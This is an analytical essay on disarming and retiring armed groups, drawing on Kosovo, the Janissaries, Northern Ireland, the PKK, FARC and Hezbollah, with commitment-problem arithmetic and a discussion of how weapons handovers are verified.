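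The compromise was the Kosovo Protection Corps, which the UN set up on 20 September 1999 with places for 3,000 full-time members and 2,000 reservists. Its tasks were disaster relief, rescue, mine clearance and rebuilding, and the UN barred it from defence and policing. The International Organization for Migration had registered about 25,700 former fighters, so the corps, including reservists, had room for only about one in five. Some of the rest joined the new police, and others needed civilian work.

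Conversion gave the KLA's commanders a salary and a respectable status under international supervision, but it also kept them together. Agim Çeku, the KLA's military chief, led the corps, and many members regarded it as an army in waiting. In 2001, when ethnic Albanian rebels took up arms in neighbouring Macedonia, a senior corps officer, Gëzim Ostreni, became their chief of staff. The United States put several other corps commanders on a sanctions list for supporting extremists in the region.

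Kosovo declared independence in 2008. The following year a lightly armed Kosovo Security Force replaced the corps and took in many of its members, and in December 2018 parliament voted to turn that force into an army. The corps did fairly well at keeping several thousand fighters occupied during a dangerous decade, but it failed to retire the KLA, since much of the KLA's command survived to help build the army its leaders had wanted in 1999. Whether that matters depends on whether one thinks Kosovo should have an army, and Serbia and many Kosovo Albanians would disagree about that.

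### Destroying

The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultan's standing infantry. By the early nineteenth century many of them were tradesmen who drew military pay and seldom drilled, but in Istanbul they could still overthrow a government. Sultan Selim III created a separate European-style infantry, and in 1807 the Janissaries joined a revolt that forced him to disband it and then deposed him. In 1808 they crushed a second attempt to create a modern corps.

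Mahmud II, who came to the throne that year, waited until 1826 to try again. He used the time to promote loyal officers within the Janissaries, strengthen the artillery and win over the senior religious scholars. In late May 1826 he announced a new drilled infantry that would draw 150 men from each of 51 Janissary battalions in the capital, or 7,650 in all. Janissary leaders agreed to the plan in writing. The recruits began drilling around 12 June, and the corps rebelled on the night of the 14th. The next day Mahmud's gunners shelled the main barracks and set it on fire. He then abolished the corps throughout the empire.

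When Mahmud destroyed the Janissaries, the force he had ready was the artillery. His new infantry had trained for only a few days and came from the Janissaries' own ranks, and he founded the army that permanently replaced them only afterward. Some histories therefore err in crediting his success to a replacement army built in advance.

Mahmud had prepared for eighteen years, and the fighting in the capital took a day. The usual estimate of the dead is about 6,000, though the sources are poor, and the government exiled many more. Janissaries in Bosnia resisted the abolition into 1827, but the corps never returned. Russia attacked in 1828, when the new army was still half trained, and the Ottomans lost the war. They had lost to Russia with the Janissaries too, so the defeat does not prove that Mahmud was wrong to abolish the corps, but he had left the empire short of experienced infantry for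 the war.

### Matching the method to the force

The governor of the invented mining district could disband his 1,000 fighters if the police can guard the road and he already has the money for their back pay. If the army needs some of them, he could offer them places as individuals and pay off the rest. The captains would more easily accept a civilian road-repair corps under their own command, but he would have to watch it for years. He should consider force only if the captains refuse all three options and he has troops who will obey him and can win quickly.

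One or two cases cannot prove a rule about any of these methods, but they do suggest what to check before choosing.

| Method | Cost and speed | What remained | Choose it if | Avoid it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disband | High cost at the start. England took several months; Iraq's order took effect at once, but its stipends came later | England: veterans in trades and one regiment. Iraq: unemployed officers with military skills and contacts | The money is ready, the officers will comply and other forces can keep order | Fighters would leave without pay or prospects |
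| Absorb as individuals | Continuing wages and slow screening | In principle, soldiers without their old units; the SDF's first deal never got this far | The army needs recruits and can screen and disperse them | Commanders can still refuse and fight |
| Absorb as a bloc | Continuing wages. Syria announced four SDF brigades in about three months, but thousands of fighters were still waiting in August | Old networks inside the army | The alternative is more fighting and the state can gradually take over command | The state cannot discipline or replace the commanders |
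| Convert | Continuing wages and supervision. Kosovo's corps opened within months and lasted about nine years | Leaders and structure, ready for a later army | The civilian work is real and outsiders can supervise it for years | The force must never be able to re-form |
| Destroy | Many deaths. Istanbul took a day, after years of preparation | A gap in defence and resistance in the provinces | The force blocks every peaceful option and loyal troops can defeat it quickly | A foreign enemy could exploit the gap, or the fighting could spread |

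## Agreeing terms that an armed side will carry out

A government that cannot or will not destroy a force needs its commanders' consent to retire it. The commanders may refuse even a generous offer, because they must disarm before they know whether the government will keep its word.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal fails because one side could break its promise once the other has given up its power to respond. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon, 2004) uses this idea to explain why a quarter of the 128 civil wars in its data, which covers 1945 to 1999, lasted at least twelve years. Their length is puzzling because, after that long, both sides should have a fair idea of each other's strength and ought to be able to find terms that both prefer to more fighting.

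According to Fearon, a government that is temporarily weak may offer rebels self-rule in their region. The rebels expect it to take the offer back once it recovers, so they keep fighting while they still can. He argues that the problem is worse when the government has a lasting interest in the region, for example because it backs settlers who want land there. It is also worse when either side can earn money during the war, since income from drugs or diamonds helps offset the cost of fighting.

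Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, applied similar reasoning to disarmament. Two countries that make peace keep their armies, so each can still defend itself if the other cheats. The two sides in a civil war have to merge or disband their forces, and afterwards neither can enforce the bargain. Of the 41 civil wars she studied, 17 led to serious talks, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire. The enemies could often agree on terms but had no safe way to carry them out.

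The invented mining militia shows how a deal can fail although both sides would gain from it. Suppose the mine earns 1 unit a year and the militia takes 0.4 by staying armed. Peace would save the governor the cost of keeping troops nearby, so he offers the militia 0.5 a year to disarm. Once it has disarmed, he could cut the payment to 0.1 and it could do nothing about it. The captains value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, and so on for each later year (a discount factor of 0.9). Their choices are then worth:

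- staying armed: 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4
- a deal the governor honours: 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5
- a deal he breaks after the first year: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.4

Suppose an outside power guarantees the deal. The captains believe the guarantee will either hold for good, with probability *p*, or fail after the first year. They will disarm only if 5*p* + 1.4(1 − *p*) is at least 4, which means *p* must be at least 0.72. If they put the chance at 70 per cent, they will keep their rifles, even if the governor is sincere.

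If the guarantee could fail in any year, it would have to be much more reliable. The captains would need about a 96 per cent chance of it holding each year, so a guarantor they trusted at 90 per cent a year would not be enough.

The governor could improve the odds of a deal in several ways. If he raised the offer to 0.6, the captains would need a one-off guarantee to hold with a probability of only 0.56. If he kept the offer at 0.5 but made it impossible to cut it below 0.3, they would need 0.44. The higher offer costs him money every year, while the floor costs him nothing as long as he keeps his word. He could also pay 2.6 units in cash on the day of the handover, and the captains would then not need to trust him at all. But that is more than six years of their present income, and he would have to trust them not to take it and hide half the rifles.

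Walter thinks real commanders are more cautious than this arithmetic implies. If a deal is broken, they may lose their lives as well as their income, and she argues that even a plan 95 per cent safe may look too dangerous to them.

### The evidence on guarantors

Walter's data cover 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. An outside power promised to protect the two sides during the transition in six of them, and all six ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. Only two of the other 35 ended that way, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. She argues that these exceptions fit her theory because neither settlement required the two sides to disband organised armies of their own. Mediation without a guarantee made little difference, and ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others.

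Zimbabwe shows how a guarantee can work. Under the 1979 Lancaster House Agreement, the guerrillas of the Patriotic Front had to gather at assembly points, where the Rhodesian army could have attacked them. Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers, some of whom stayed with the guerrillas there. Robert Mugabe, one of the guerrilla leaders, later called the soldiers' presence "really vital". The negotiators also put many of the assembly points near the Mozambican and Zambian borders so that the fighters could escape if the deal collapsed. White settlers could also leave, because they had dual British citizenship, and they kept a fifth of the seats in the lower house of parliament.

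From cases like this, Walter concluded that a credible guarantor needs its own reason to care about the outcome, enough force to punish a violation and a visible sign that it will act, such as troops at the assembly points. It does not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians thought Britain favoured them, which probably made them more willing to take the risk.

She also found that guarantors sent fewer troops where the settlement itself gave each side more protection. Sudan's 1972 agreement gave the south its own government and half the places in the army's southern command. The only outside guarantee was a promise from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. Lebanon's 1958 settlement did little more than create a coalition cabinet, but about 14,000 American troops backed it.

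Outsiders may offer guarantees only where peace is already likely, so Walter repeated her test on the 17 wars with serious talks. The link remained strong, since all six guaranteed settlements lasted but only two of the other eleven sets of talks succeeded. She also pointed to Uganda in 1985 and Chad in 1979, where the parties had agreed on how to share power but the promised peacekeepers never came or came too late. This evidence supports her case but doesn't settle it, because foreign governments could still have chosen the most promising of the 17 negotiations. Two decades later, Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, found that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

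Walter's definitions may also have favoured her theory. She classed a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, so a similar force that failed might not have counted. Both of her strongest guarantees were in Lebanon, and one was the Arab force, mostly Syrian, that entered in 1976. Most historians date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990, so they would not regard the 1976 settlement as lasting.

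Another problem for her argument is that the peace in Sudan lasted until 1983, even though army officers deposed its guarantor, Haile Selassie, in 1974, only two years after he gave his promise. The peace broke down around the time Sudan's president dissolved the southern government, roughly as Fearon's theory would predict. The terms inside Sudan apparently did more to keep the peace than the guarantor did.

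*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether guarantees need to be backed by force. El Salvador's civil war ended in 1992 and Guatemala's in 1996, and in both countries the United Nations sent missions that could observe and report but not compel anyone. Neither country has returned to civil war. Walter had warned that unarmed observers would do little good, so these cases count against the strong version of her claim. A guarantor probably helps most when the two sides still have separate armies and little else to protect them.

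### What each remedy fails to cover

The two sides can exchange concessions in stages, so that neither has to risk everything at once. The militia might hand over 100 rifles when the governor pays the first instalment, and another 100 when he releases its prisoners. Each stage lets both sides test the other's good faith at little risk. Walter objects that the militia must eventually reach a point where it can no longer defend itself. A governor who means to cheat can behave well until then, and captains who foresee this will stall before the last stages. A staged exchange works better if the most valuable concessions come late and are hard to reverse.

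A guarantor can provide security during the dangerous months around the handover, but its troops usually leave afterwards. The Commonwealth force left Zimbabwe in 1980. From 1983 the new government's soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, the stronghold of a rival party that had been part of the Patriotic Front. Although the settlement had protected the guerrillas from the Rhodesian army, nobody had promised to protect the rival guerrilla parties from each other.

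Legal protection, such as an amnesty or a suspended sentence, deals with the fear of prison but does not stop a private enemy from taking revenge. A law is harder to reverse than a minister's promise, although a later parliament can still repeal it. An amnesty that covers ordinary fighters but excludes their commanders can fail because the commanders decide whether to hand over the weapons.

A deal can give the group another, political way to pursue its aims, through a legal party, reserved seats or regional self-government. This does little good if its politicians cannot campaign safely. In 1985, during peace talks, Colombia's FARC guerrillas and their allies founded a party called the Patriotic Union. Over the following years, paramilitaries, drug traffickers and members of the security forces killed thousands of its members, including two presidential candidates. FARC had kept its weapons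 and did not complete a peace deal until 2016. A party can also lose elections fairly, and its former fighters may then doubt that the deal was worth making.

Negotiators often avoid these problems by saying little about weapons. Muggah and Rieger (2012), in *Negotiating disarmament and demobilisation in peace processes*, reviewed 37 comprehensive peace agreements and found that none gave disarmament more than about a page. Negotiators tended to leave it to the end of the talks. Armed groups can hear the word "disarmament" as a demand to surrender, and it nearly derailed the negotiations over Afghanistan and Nepal. In Northern Ireland the parties signed an agreement with a vague clause on weapons and argued over it for the next seven years.

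### Northern Ireland

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought British rule in Northern Ireland for most of three decades before it declared a ceasefire in August 1994. The British government wanted it to give up some weapons before its political ally, Sinn Féin, could join talks on the region's future. The IRA regarded this as a demand for surrender. In January 1996 an international panel under the former US senator George Mitchell proposed that talks and disarmament take place at the same time. The IRA ended its ceasefire the following month with a bomb in London's Docklands that killed two people. It declared another ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin entered the talks that September, though the IRA had not handed over any weapons.

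By then the British and Irish governments had created the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning under a retired Canadian general, John de Chastelain. It was to oversee the disposal of weapons held by the IRA and by the loyalist groups on the other side. Laws in both countries barred prosecuting people for possessing weapons they handed over, and limited forensic tests that might have linked the weapons to old crimes. The commission belonged to neither side and could negotiate directly with armed groups whose rivals would not speak to them.

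In the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, the political parties promised to use any influence they had to get all paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums that May. The IRA did not sign the agreement, which did not clearly make Sinn Féin's seats in government or the release of prisoners depend on a handover of weapons. By the end of July 2000, the British government had released more than 400 prisoners, and the IRA had still not given up any guns.

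Unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, thought Sinn Féin was benefiting from peace while its allies kept their weapons. The largest unionist party agreed in late 1999 to share power with Sinn Féin, expecting disarmament to follow. When it did not, the British government suspended the new institutions in February 2000. The deadline for disarmament passed that May.

As a partial step, the IRA had offered earlier in the month to put its arms "beyond use", a phrase that did not imply handing them to the British, and to let outsiders inspect some of its dumps. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, then a South African businessman and politician, visited the dumps three times and reported that nobody had used the weapons. The British government restored the institutions, and the two governments extended the deadline to June 2001. The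 IRA missed that deadline too, and the unionist first minister, David Trimble, resigned.

On 23 October 2001 the commission announced that it had seen the IRA put some of its arms, ammunition and explosives beyond use. By then the IRA was under unusual pressure from the United States. Colombian police had arrested three Irish republicans in August on suspicion of training FARC guerrillas, and the attacks of 11 September had made Americans less tolerant of armed groups. Britain began demolishing army watchtowers within days of the announcement, and Trimble soon returned to office. The IRA carried out a second round of decommissioning in April 2002.

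De Chastelain said the third round, in October 2003, was larger than the earlier ones, but the IRA would not let him give details. Without them, Trimble decided that he could not persuade his supporters to accept the result, and he halted a planned agreement to restore the institutions, which Britain had suspended again a year earlier. In December 2004 another deal failed when Ian Paisley, whose Democratic Unionist Party had become the largest unionist party, insisted on photographs of the disarmament. The IRA refused, saying that he wanted to humiliate it.

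The IRA's position worsened over the next few months. Police blamed it for a £26.5 million bank robbery in Belfast, which the IRA denied. It also expelled three members over the murder of a Catholic man, Robert McCartney. In July 2005 it ordered an end to its armed campaign. On 26 September the commission reported that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use. A Catholic priest, Alec Reid, and a former president of the Methodist Church in Ireland, Harold Good, had watched the disarmament and vouched for it publicly.

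The commission made an inventory and said it matched the estimates of the British and Irish security forces. It never published the list, so the public had to take the word of the commissioners and the two clergymen. Paisley dismissed the clergymen because the IRA had approved them. In early 2006 a separate monitoring body said it had received reports that some weapons remained, although it did not think they undermined the IRA's decision to end its campaign. Paisley's party nevertheless agreed to share power with Sinn Féin in May 2007, after Sinn Féin accepted the police.

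Disarmament took eleven years from the first ceasefire and ended more than five years after the original deadline. It is hard to say how much the commission contributed, because American pressure, the scandals of 2004 and 2005 and Sinn Féin's electoral success also pushed the IRA to disarm. Elections may have mattered most, since by 2003 Sinn Féin was the largest Irish nationalist party in Northern Ireland and its leaders had influence that did not depend on the IRA's guns. The commission let the IRA disarm without surrendering to its enemy, but the secrecy that made this acceptable to the IRA also made unionists slower to believe that it had disarmed.

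### The PKK in Turkey

Turkey has chosen almost the opposite order for the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which has fought the Turkish state since 1984. The PKK has to disarm completely before its members receive any legal relief.

The process began in October 2024, when Devlet Bahçeli, a nationalist ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, unexpectedly approached Kurdish politicians. According to KurdPress, Abdullah Öcalan, the PKK's founder, imprisoned since 1999, called on the group in February 2025 to disarm and dissolve, and the PKK announced in May that it would. In July, thirty of its members burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq, and in October the group said it was withdrawing its forces from Turkey.

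Turkey's parliament passed a law on the process in August 2026 with 467 votes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) describes the steps the law requires. Security agencies must first find that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and surrendered all its weapons and ammunition. The National Security Council, which Erdoğan chairs, must then confirm the finding and publish it. Only then can members apply for relief, and they have six months to do so.

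Under the law, courts will defer prosecutions and sentences for five years where the maximum penalty is 15 years or less, and for ten years in more serious cases. A person who commits a terrorist offence during that time loses the deferral. The law excludes intentional killings committed as part of the PKK's activities, and offences from before June 2005 that carry a life sentence.

Cemil Bayik, a senior PKK leader, objected in September that the law did not link disarmament to democratic reform. According to The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*, he wanted legal recognition of the Kurdish language and local self-government, and he complained that the law left out Öcalan and other senior figures. About 230 of them reportedly cannot return to Turkey and might live in a safe zone in northern Iraq instead. Their exclusion may be the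 weakest part of the arrangement, because the people who control the weapons seem to have the least to gain from giving them up.

Ordinary members also have reason to be cautious. Mustafa Karasu, another PKK leader, asked whether members who return could take part in politics or would risk arrest. Turkish prosecutors have often brought terrorism charges against Kurdish politicians, and a new conviction could put an old sentence back into force.

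Turkey also has understandable reasons for insisting on disarmament first. If it suspended thousands of prosecutions while the PKK still had its arsenal, it would give up much of its leverage, as unionists thought Britain had done in Northern Ireland. Parliament's large majority also makes the promise more believable than a minister's pledge. But Turkey has no equivalent of de Chastelain's commission, and its own intelligence service and security council decide whether the PKK has complied. The Jerusalem Post reported that authorities in Baghdad and Iraq's Kurdistan region would help to verify withdrawals from 72 positions along the border, but those authorities cannot compel Turkey to grant the relief.

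In September, the plan was for about 3,800 PKK members at 18 camps to surrender their weapons, and for the group to leave its border camps and caves by 1 October. The withdrawals have run late. Daily Sabah (2026), a pro-government newspaper, cites Turkish security sources as saying that the PKK left four sites in northern Iraq on 8 October and another 14 in the Hakurk region on 18 November. Daily Sabah's *Parliament gears up for monitoring terror-free Türkiye* reports Erdoğan's later claim that nearly all the caves in three border regions are clear. Empty caves are useful evidence of withdrawal, but the fighters may have taken their weapons with them.

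Government sources had said that the security council would confirm the disarmament at its meeting on 26 November, but it did not. In its statement, which the Turkish news site bianet published in full, the council said that it had assessed "concrete progress" and that work under the law would continue. It still named the PKK first among the terrorist threats to the country. The law gives the council no deadline for confirming the disarmament.

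Karasu called the absence of a decision unserious. He argued that the PKK's dissolution and withdrawal from Turkey should have been enough, although the law also requires it to surrender all its weapons. Takvim's *Terörü bitirecek göz "Vira Bismillah" diyor! İzleme Komisyonu'ndan ilk toplantı* (2026) reported on 2 December that officials were considering a threshold of 80 per cent. The claim comes from a pro-government tabloid and is unconfirmed. If it is true, officials have recognised that they may never be able to prove a complete handover, but they would still need a reliable total to calculate the 80 per cent.

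The same article named planned handover sites in three provinces of Iraq's Kurdistan region, so much of the collection apparently has yet to happen. KurdPress mentions reports that the council might hold an extra meeting in December. Before the November meeting, Türkiye Gazetesi's *Gözler MGK'da* (2026) had raised the possibility that confirmation would be delayed until 2027.

Turkey could reduce the PKK's risk without giving up most of its own leverage. It could set a deadline for the council to accept or reject the security agencies' finding, and require the council to give reasons. It could also release seriously ill prisoners as the handovers proceed, since Karasu has complained about their continued detention. Each step would give the PKK's leaders some evidence of Turkey's intentions before they surrendered the last weapons, though neither would protect the group if the government later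 changed its mind.

A parliamentary committee to monitor the process met for the first time on 4 December. It has 19 seats, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Monitoring panel holds first meeting on anti-terror bid* reports that only 15 members took part because two opposition parties refused to join. Opposition members who attended asked the committee to monitor democratic reforms as well as disarmament, according to bianet's *Meclis’te barış sürecinin yeni aşaması* (2026). The speaker of parliament, Numan Kurtulmuş, said in NTV's *İzleme Komisyonu ilk kez toplandı* (2026) that the committee would question officials and make recommendations but would not rule on individual cases. The security council still has no deadline for its decision.

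## Collecting weapons and verifying the count

To check a disarmament such as the PKK's, an outsider needs to know how many weapons the group had and how many it handed over. The number handed over is much easier to get right.

### The procedure

The first count usually comes from a baseline declaration, in which the group lists its fighters, units, weapons and stores. Commanders may report too many fighters to win more benefits and too few weapons so that they can hide some. The UN's DDR standards therefore tell planners to gather their own information as well. Useful sources include defectors, captured documents and records of rifles stolen from state armouries.

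Negotiators sometimes settle on a quota instead. The 2005 peace agreement for Aceh, in Indonesia, required the separatist Free Aceh Movement to hand in 840 weapons. European and Southeast Asian monitors received 1,018, rejected 178 and accepted the other 840. The peace has held, but 840 was a negotiated number and may not match how many weapons the movement owned.

The fighters then gather at assembly sites, or mobile teams go to them if they are scattered. Under the UN standards, specialists first meet the fighters at a pick-up point, check that every weapon is unloaded and set aside unstable ammunition. The fighters carry their weapons to the disarmament site only after these checks.

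Officials at the site decide who is eligible for the programme. They may ask for a working weapon, a name on the commander's list, or proof that the applicant can take a rifle apart and reassemble it. Requiring everyone to bring a weapon excludes cooks, porters and medics, many of them women, as well as fighters who shared a rifle. Children do not have to hand in a weapon to get help.

Staff record each weapon's make, model, calibre and serial number, note who brought it and attach a tag. If a rifle has no serial number, they give it one. These records keep staff from counting the same rifle twice. If police later find a rifle at a crime scene, they can use the records to tell whether it was taken from the store or never reached it.

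Guards keep weapons and ammunition in separate stores and recount them regularly. In Nepal in 2007, the Maoist rebels kept the keys to the containers that held their weapons, while UN monitors watched the containers with cameras and alarms. The rebels could have taken their rifles back, but the monitors would have noticed. Keeping that access made storage easier for the rebels to accept, though storage was only a temporary measure until someone removed the weapons permanently.

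The UN standards generally recommend destroying the weapons rather than giving them to the national army. Workers cut up or melt the guns, and specialists blow up explosives that are too dangerous to move. Other teams search for caches, preferably with a guide from the armed group, because buried caches may be mined.

Whoever certifies the result at the end can truthfully state that they received 720 rifles from the hypothetical mining militia and destroyed them all, but they can rarely state that the militia has no others.

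### Who does the checking

The state has police, courts and the legal power to search without the group's consent. But its officials may sympathise with the group or fear it, so the group's enemies may not believe their count. The fighters may worry that the state will use a register of members to arrest them.

The former enemy often knows the most about the arsenal and has the strongest motive to find missing weapons. But the armed group will rarely let it inspect, because its inspectors could pass on the locations of tunnels for air strikes. If certifying the count would oblige the former enemy to withdraw its troops, it also has a reason never to accept the count.

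A neutral body can usually get access because both sides accept it, but it mostly sees what the group chooses to show. It may also have to keep secrets to be let in, as the commission in Northern Ireland did.

Colombia combined these approaches when it disarmed the FARC guerrillas in 2017. The government, the FARC and the UN monitored the ceasefire together, so each side could watch the other. Only the UN's unarmed observers registered and stored the weapons, so the FARC did not have to hand them to the government.

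### The FARC's handover in 2017

About 6,900 FARC members gathered in 26 camps in early 2017. On 26 June the UN mission announced that it had stored 7,132 weapons. These were all the individual weapons of the members registered in the camps, except for some that guards would keep until August.

The mission's final count, in September, was 8,994 weapons, about 1.77 million rounds of ammunition, 38 tonnes of explosives, 11,015 grenades and 3,528 anti-personnel mines. Hundreds of the weapons came from caches. The FARC had reported 1,027 caches, and the mission had cleared about 750 of them when it finished its work and left the rest to the government. A count that ended in June would have missed about a fifth of the weapons the UN eventually collected.

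Analysts often judge a collection by the number of weapons per fighter. The FARC's ratio was 1.30 if the count covers only people in the camps. It falls to 0.69 if the count covers the about 13,000 people the government later accredited as former members, including prisoners and part-time militia members who had not lived in the camps.

| Group | People counted | Weapons | Weapons per person |
|---|---|---|---|
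| FARC, members in the camps | about 6,900 | 8,994 | 1.30 |
| FARC, all accredited members | about 13,000 | 8,994 | 0.69 |
| Colombian paramilitaries (AUC), 2003–2006 | 31,671 | 18,051 | 0.57 |
| Liberian armed groups, 2003–2004 | 103,019 | 28,314 | 0.27 |
| Nepal's Maoists, 2007 | 19,602 | 3,475 | 0.18 |

A low ratio suggests that the group has hidden weapons or enrolled people who never fought, though some groups really are short of guns. The FARC's ratio was high on either count. But a high ratio doesn't prove that a handover was complete. A force of 1,000 fighters that surrenders all of its 1,000 rifles has a ratio of 1, and so does a force of the same size that owns 1,500 rifles and hides 500. The ratio also gives a pistol and a machine gun equal weight, and it leaves out units that never came to the camps, such as the FARC units that rejected the peace deal and kept their weapons.

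Serial numbers allow a better check. Suppose the governor in the mining district has a list of the serial numbers of 200 rifles that the militia took from a police armoury. The militia hands in 720 rifles, including 150 on his list. If the listed rifles were as likely to be handed in as the others, the militia has handed in 75 per cent of its stock. It therefore started with about 960 rifles and still has about 240. The estimate fails if the commanders know about the list, because they can hand in all 200 listed rifles and hide others.

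### How collections go wrong

Fighters often hand in their worst weapons and keep the good ones. Monitors can test whether each weapon works and reject scrap, as they did in Aceh. They can also compare the types they receive with those the group used in the war. A high count is weak evidence of disarmament if a militia that fought with machine guns surrenders only hunting rifles.

Disarmament benefits attract people who never fought. Planners in Liberia expected about 38,000 fighters, but more than 103,000 people went through the programme. Applicants could qualify with 150 rounds of ammunition instead of a gun, so a commander could hand out rounds to relatives and neighbours and take part of the $300 each received.

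Fighters can use the cash they get for weapons to buy new ones. If a programme pays $300 for a rifle that costs $150 across the border, a fighter can sell one and buy two. Neighbouring programmes can also compete for weapons. Côte d'Ivoire planned to pay its fighters about $900, and some Liberians took their weapons there hoping to get it. Programmes can reduce the problem by paying people for completing training instead, or by giving the benefit to a whole village.

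Whole units may also stay away, and a national total can hide their absence. In Nepal the UN first registered 32,250 people in the Maoist camps. When it returned to interview them, 8,640 were absent, and it disqualified another 4,008 because they had been under 18 or had joined too late. A count for each unit, signed by its commander, would at least show which units were missing people.

### Hezbollah

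Lebanon has a harder task than Colombia did, because Hezbollah has not agreed to disarm. Lebanese soldiers have to search for weapons without a declaration to compare with what they find.

The Taif Agreement of 1989, which ended Lebanon's civil war, required all militias to dissolve and give their weapons to the state. Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* (2026) points out that the agreement made no exception for Hezbollah and dealt with Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon in a separate chapter, without making disarmament depend on a withdrawal. The other main militias gave up their heavy weapons in 1991, but the Lebanese government and Syria, whose troops dominated the country, exempted Hezbollah in practice because they treated it as a legitimate resistance to Israel. When Israel withdrew in 2000, Hezbollah argued that a disputed strip of border land was still under occupation, and kept its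 weapons. It fought Israel in 2006 and again from October 2023.

The next settlement, the United States and France's *Announcement of a Cessation of Hostilities and Related Commitments* (2024), required the Lebanese army to dismantle military sites and confiscate unauthorised weapons, starting south of the Litani River. Israel was to withdraw in phases within 60 days. A US-chaired committee that included France and the UN peacekeeping force would monitor both sides. Israel kept troops at several posts after the deadline.

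In August 2025 Lebanon's government decided that only the state could hold weapons. The army drew up a plan to finish disarmament south of the Litani River by the end of the year, but most of the remaining work had no defined timetable, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. In January 2026 the army announced that it had substantially completed the first phase but could not reach some locations, according to Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*. Just Security's *Washington Is Backing the Wrong Lebanon Strategy* adds that disarmament elsewhere stalled, as Hezbollah refused further steps and Israel continued its airstrikes.

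The army claimed control of one area, but Hezbollah could still fight. Naharnet's *Qassem again rejects Lebanon-Israel deal, refuses 'surrender'* (2026) recounts that the group attacked Israel on 2 March and drew Lebanon into the regional war over Iran. The Lebanese government banned Hezbollah's military activities the same day. Israel responded to the attack with heavy bombing and a ground invasion. Lebanese authorities say the war has killed more than 4,300 people and displaced more than a million.

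A ceasefire plan announced in early June required Hezbollah to remove all its operatives from south of the Litani, according to Naharnet's *The 'pilot zones' and the plan for a Lebanon ceasefire* (2026). The operatives may have returned only to fight the invasion, so this requirement does not prove the army's January claim false. But the army's control of the area had not kept them out.

#### The June framework and the pilot zones

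On 26 June Israel, Lebanon and the United States signed a framework that ties Israel's withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament. Under the text published in Naharnet's *Full text of Lebanon-Israel framework agreement*, the Israeli and Lebanese armies choose small pilot zones. Once someone confirms that armed groups there have disarmed and that their infrastructure is gone, the Lebanese army takes full responsibility, reconstruction begins and residents return. Israel withdraws zone by zone. The framework leaves the details to a security annex and does not name a verifier, although the United States promises to help with verification.

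Analysts describe the order of steps in Lebanon differently. According to the Middle East Institute, Israeli troops clear an area, a third party checks it and the Lebanese army then moves in. The Washington Institute's *Lebanon’s Framework Is Stuck in Neutral* describes the Lebanese army disarming Hezbollah first, which triggers an Israeli withdrawal.

The first handover followed neither order exactly. The programme began on 20 July and covered three villages. Nobody had certified one of them, Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh, but Reuters' *Lebanese army deploys in southern town after Israeli withdrawal, official says* (2026) reports that Lebanese troops started to deploy there on 21 July, after Israeli forces had left.

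The Lebanese army soon reported seizing weapons. Three weeks later, an Israeli official acknowledged in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli officials question LAF's progress in Hezbollah disarmament pilot* that the army had found caches, but called this "still not enough". By late August, Israel had told Washington that the plan had failed, according to an Israeli security source in Naharnet's *Israel says pilot zones scheme has ‘failed’* (2026). The source complained that the army was not destroying sites even when Israel supplied their coordinates.

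Private homes are the main gap in the searches. The Washington Institute's *Making Lebanon's Pilot Zones Work at the Tampa Talks and Beyond* explains that soldiers normally need a prosecutor's approval to search a home and can do so only between 5 a.m. and 8 p.m. Officers who break the rules could face prosecution. The paper, co-written by someone who has sued Hezbollah in Lebanese courts, argues that the law already allows such searches and that the government lacks the will to order them. It also claims that the army has made no effort to take control of Hezbollah's weapons in the zones, which is hard to reconcile with the caches that the Israeli official acknowledged.

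Ynet's *Hezbollah is back* reports that civilian organisations linked to Hezbollah have returned to Zawtar al-Gharbiyeh. Its clearest example is a health service that recovered the bodies of Hezbollah members while Lebanese soldiers stood by. This shows that the group is still present in the village, but it is weak evidence about weapons. Hezbollah is a political party with seats in parliament, and the government's March ban covered only its military and security activities. Israel is asking for more than disarmament if it wants every Hezbollah institution out of a zone before it will accept a certificate.

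#### The November assessment

The Washington Institute's assessment of 3 November found that nobody had certified any of the initial zones. Military talks in Tampa, Florida, on 20–22 October had ended without agreement on how to verify them, and the United States had not found a verifier that both governments would accept.

Assaf Orion, who wrote the assessment, once headed strategic planning in the Israeli army. He blames a lack of political will in Beirut more than the Lebanese army's abilities or the missing verifier. Recent events only partly support him, because the government has been cautious but has acted. In October security forces stopped a vehicle carrying about 780 kilograms of explosives, which Hezbollah admitted were its own. The cabinet put off a decision on sending the case to a special court, but prosecutors charged 13 Hezbollah members anyway.

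Orion also understates the problem of verification. Even a determined army would need to know what counts as a cleared village and who decides. Otherwise, Israel can keep asking for another search while Lebanon claims to have done enough. His proposals partly address this. According to Lebanon 24's Arabic summary of the assessment, he wants clear conditions for each zone, independent technical teams to inspect and certify sites, and a stated Israeli step in return.

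#### Three positions on who goes first

Israel will not withdraw further until someone has verified the first zones. Its delegation refused to add new zones at talks in Rome in August, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *Lebanon’s False Bet on US Mediation*. Israel has reason to distrust the Lebanese army's word, since Hezbollah attacked less than two months after the January announcement.

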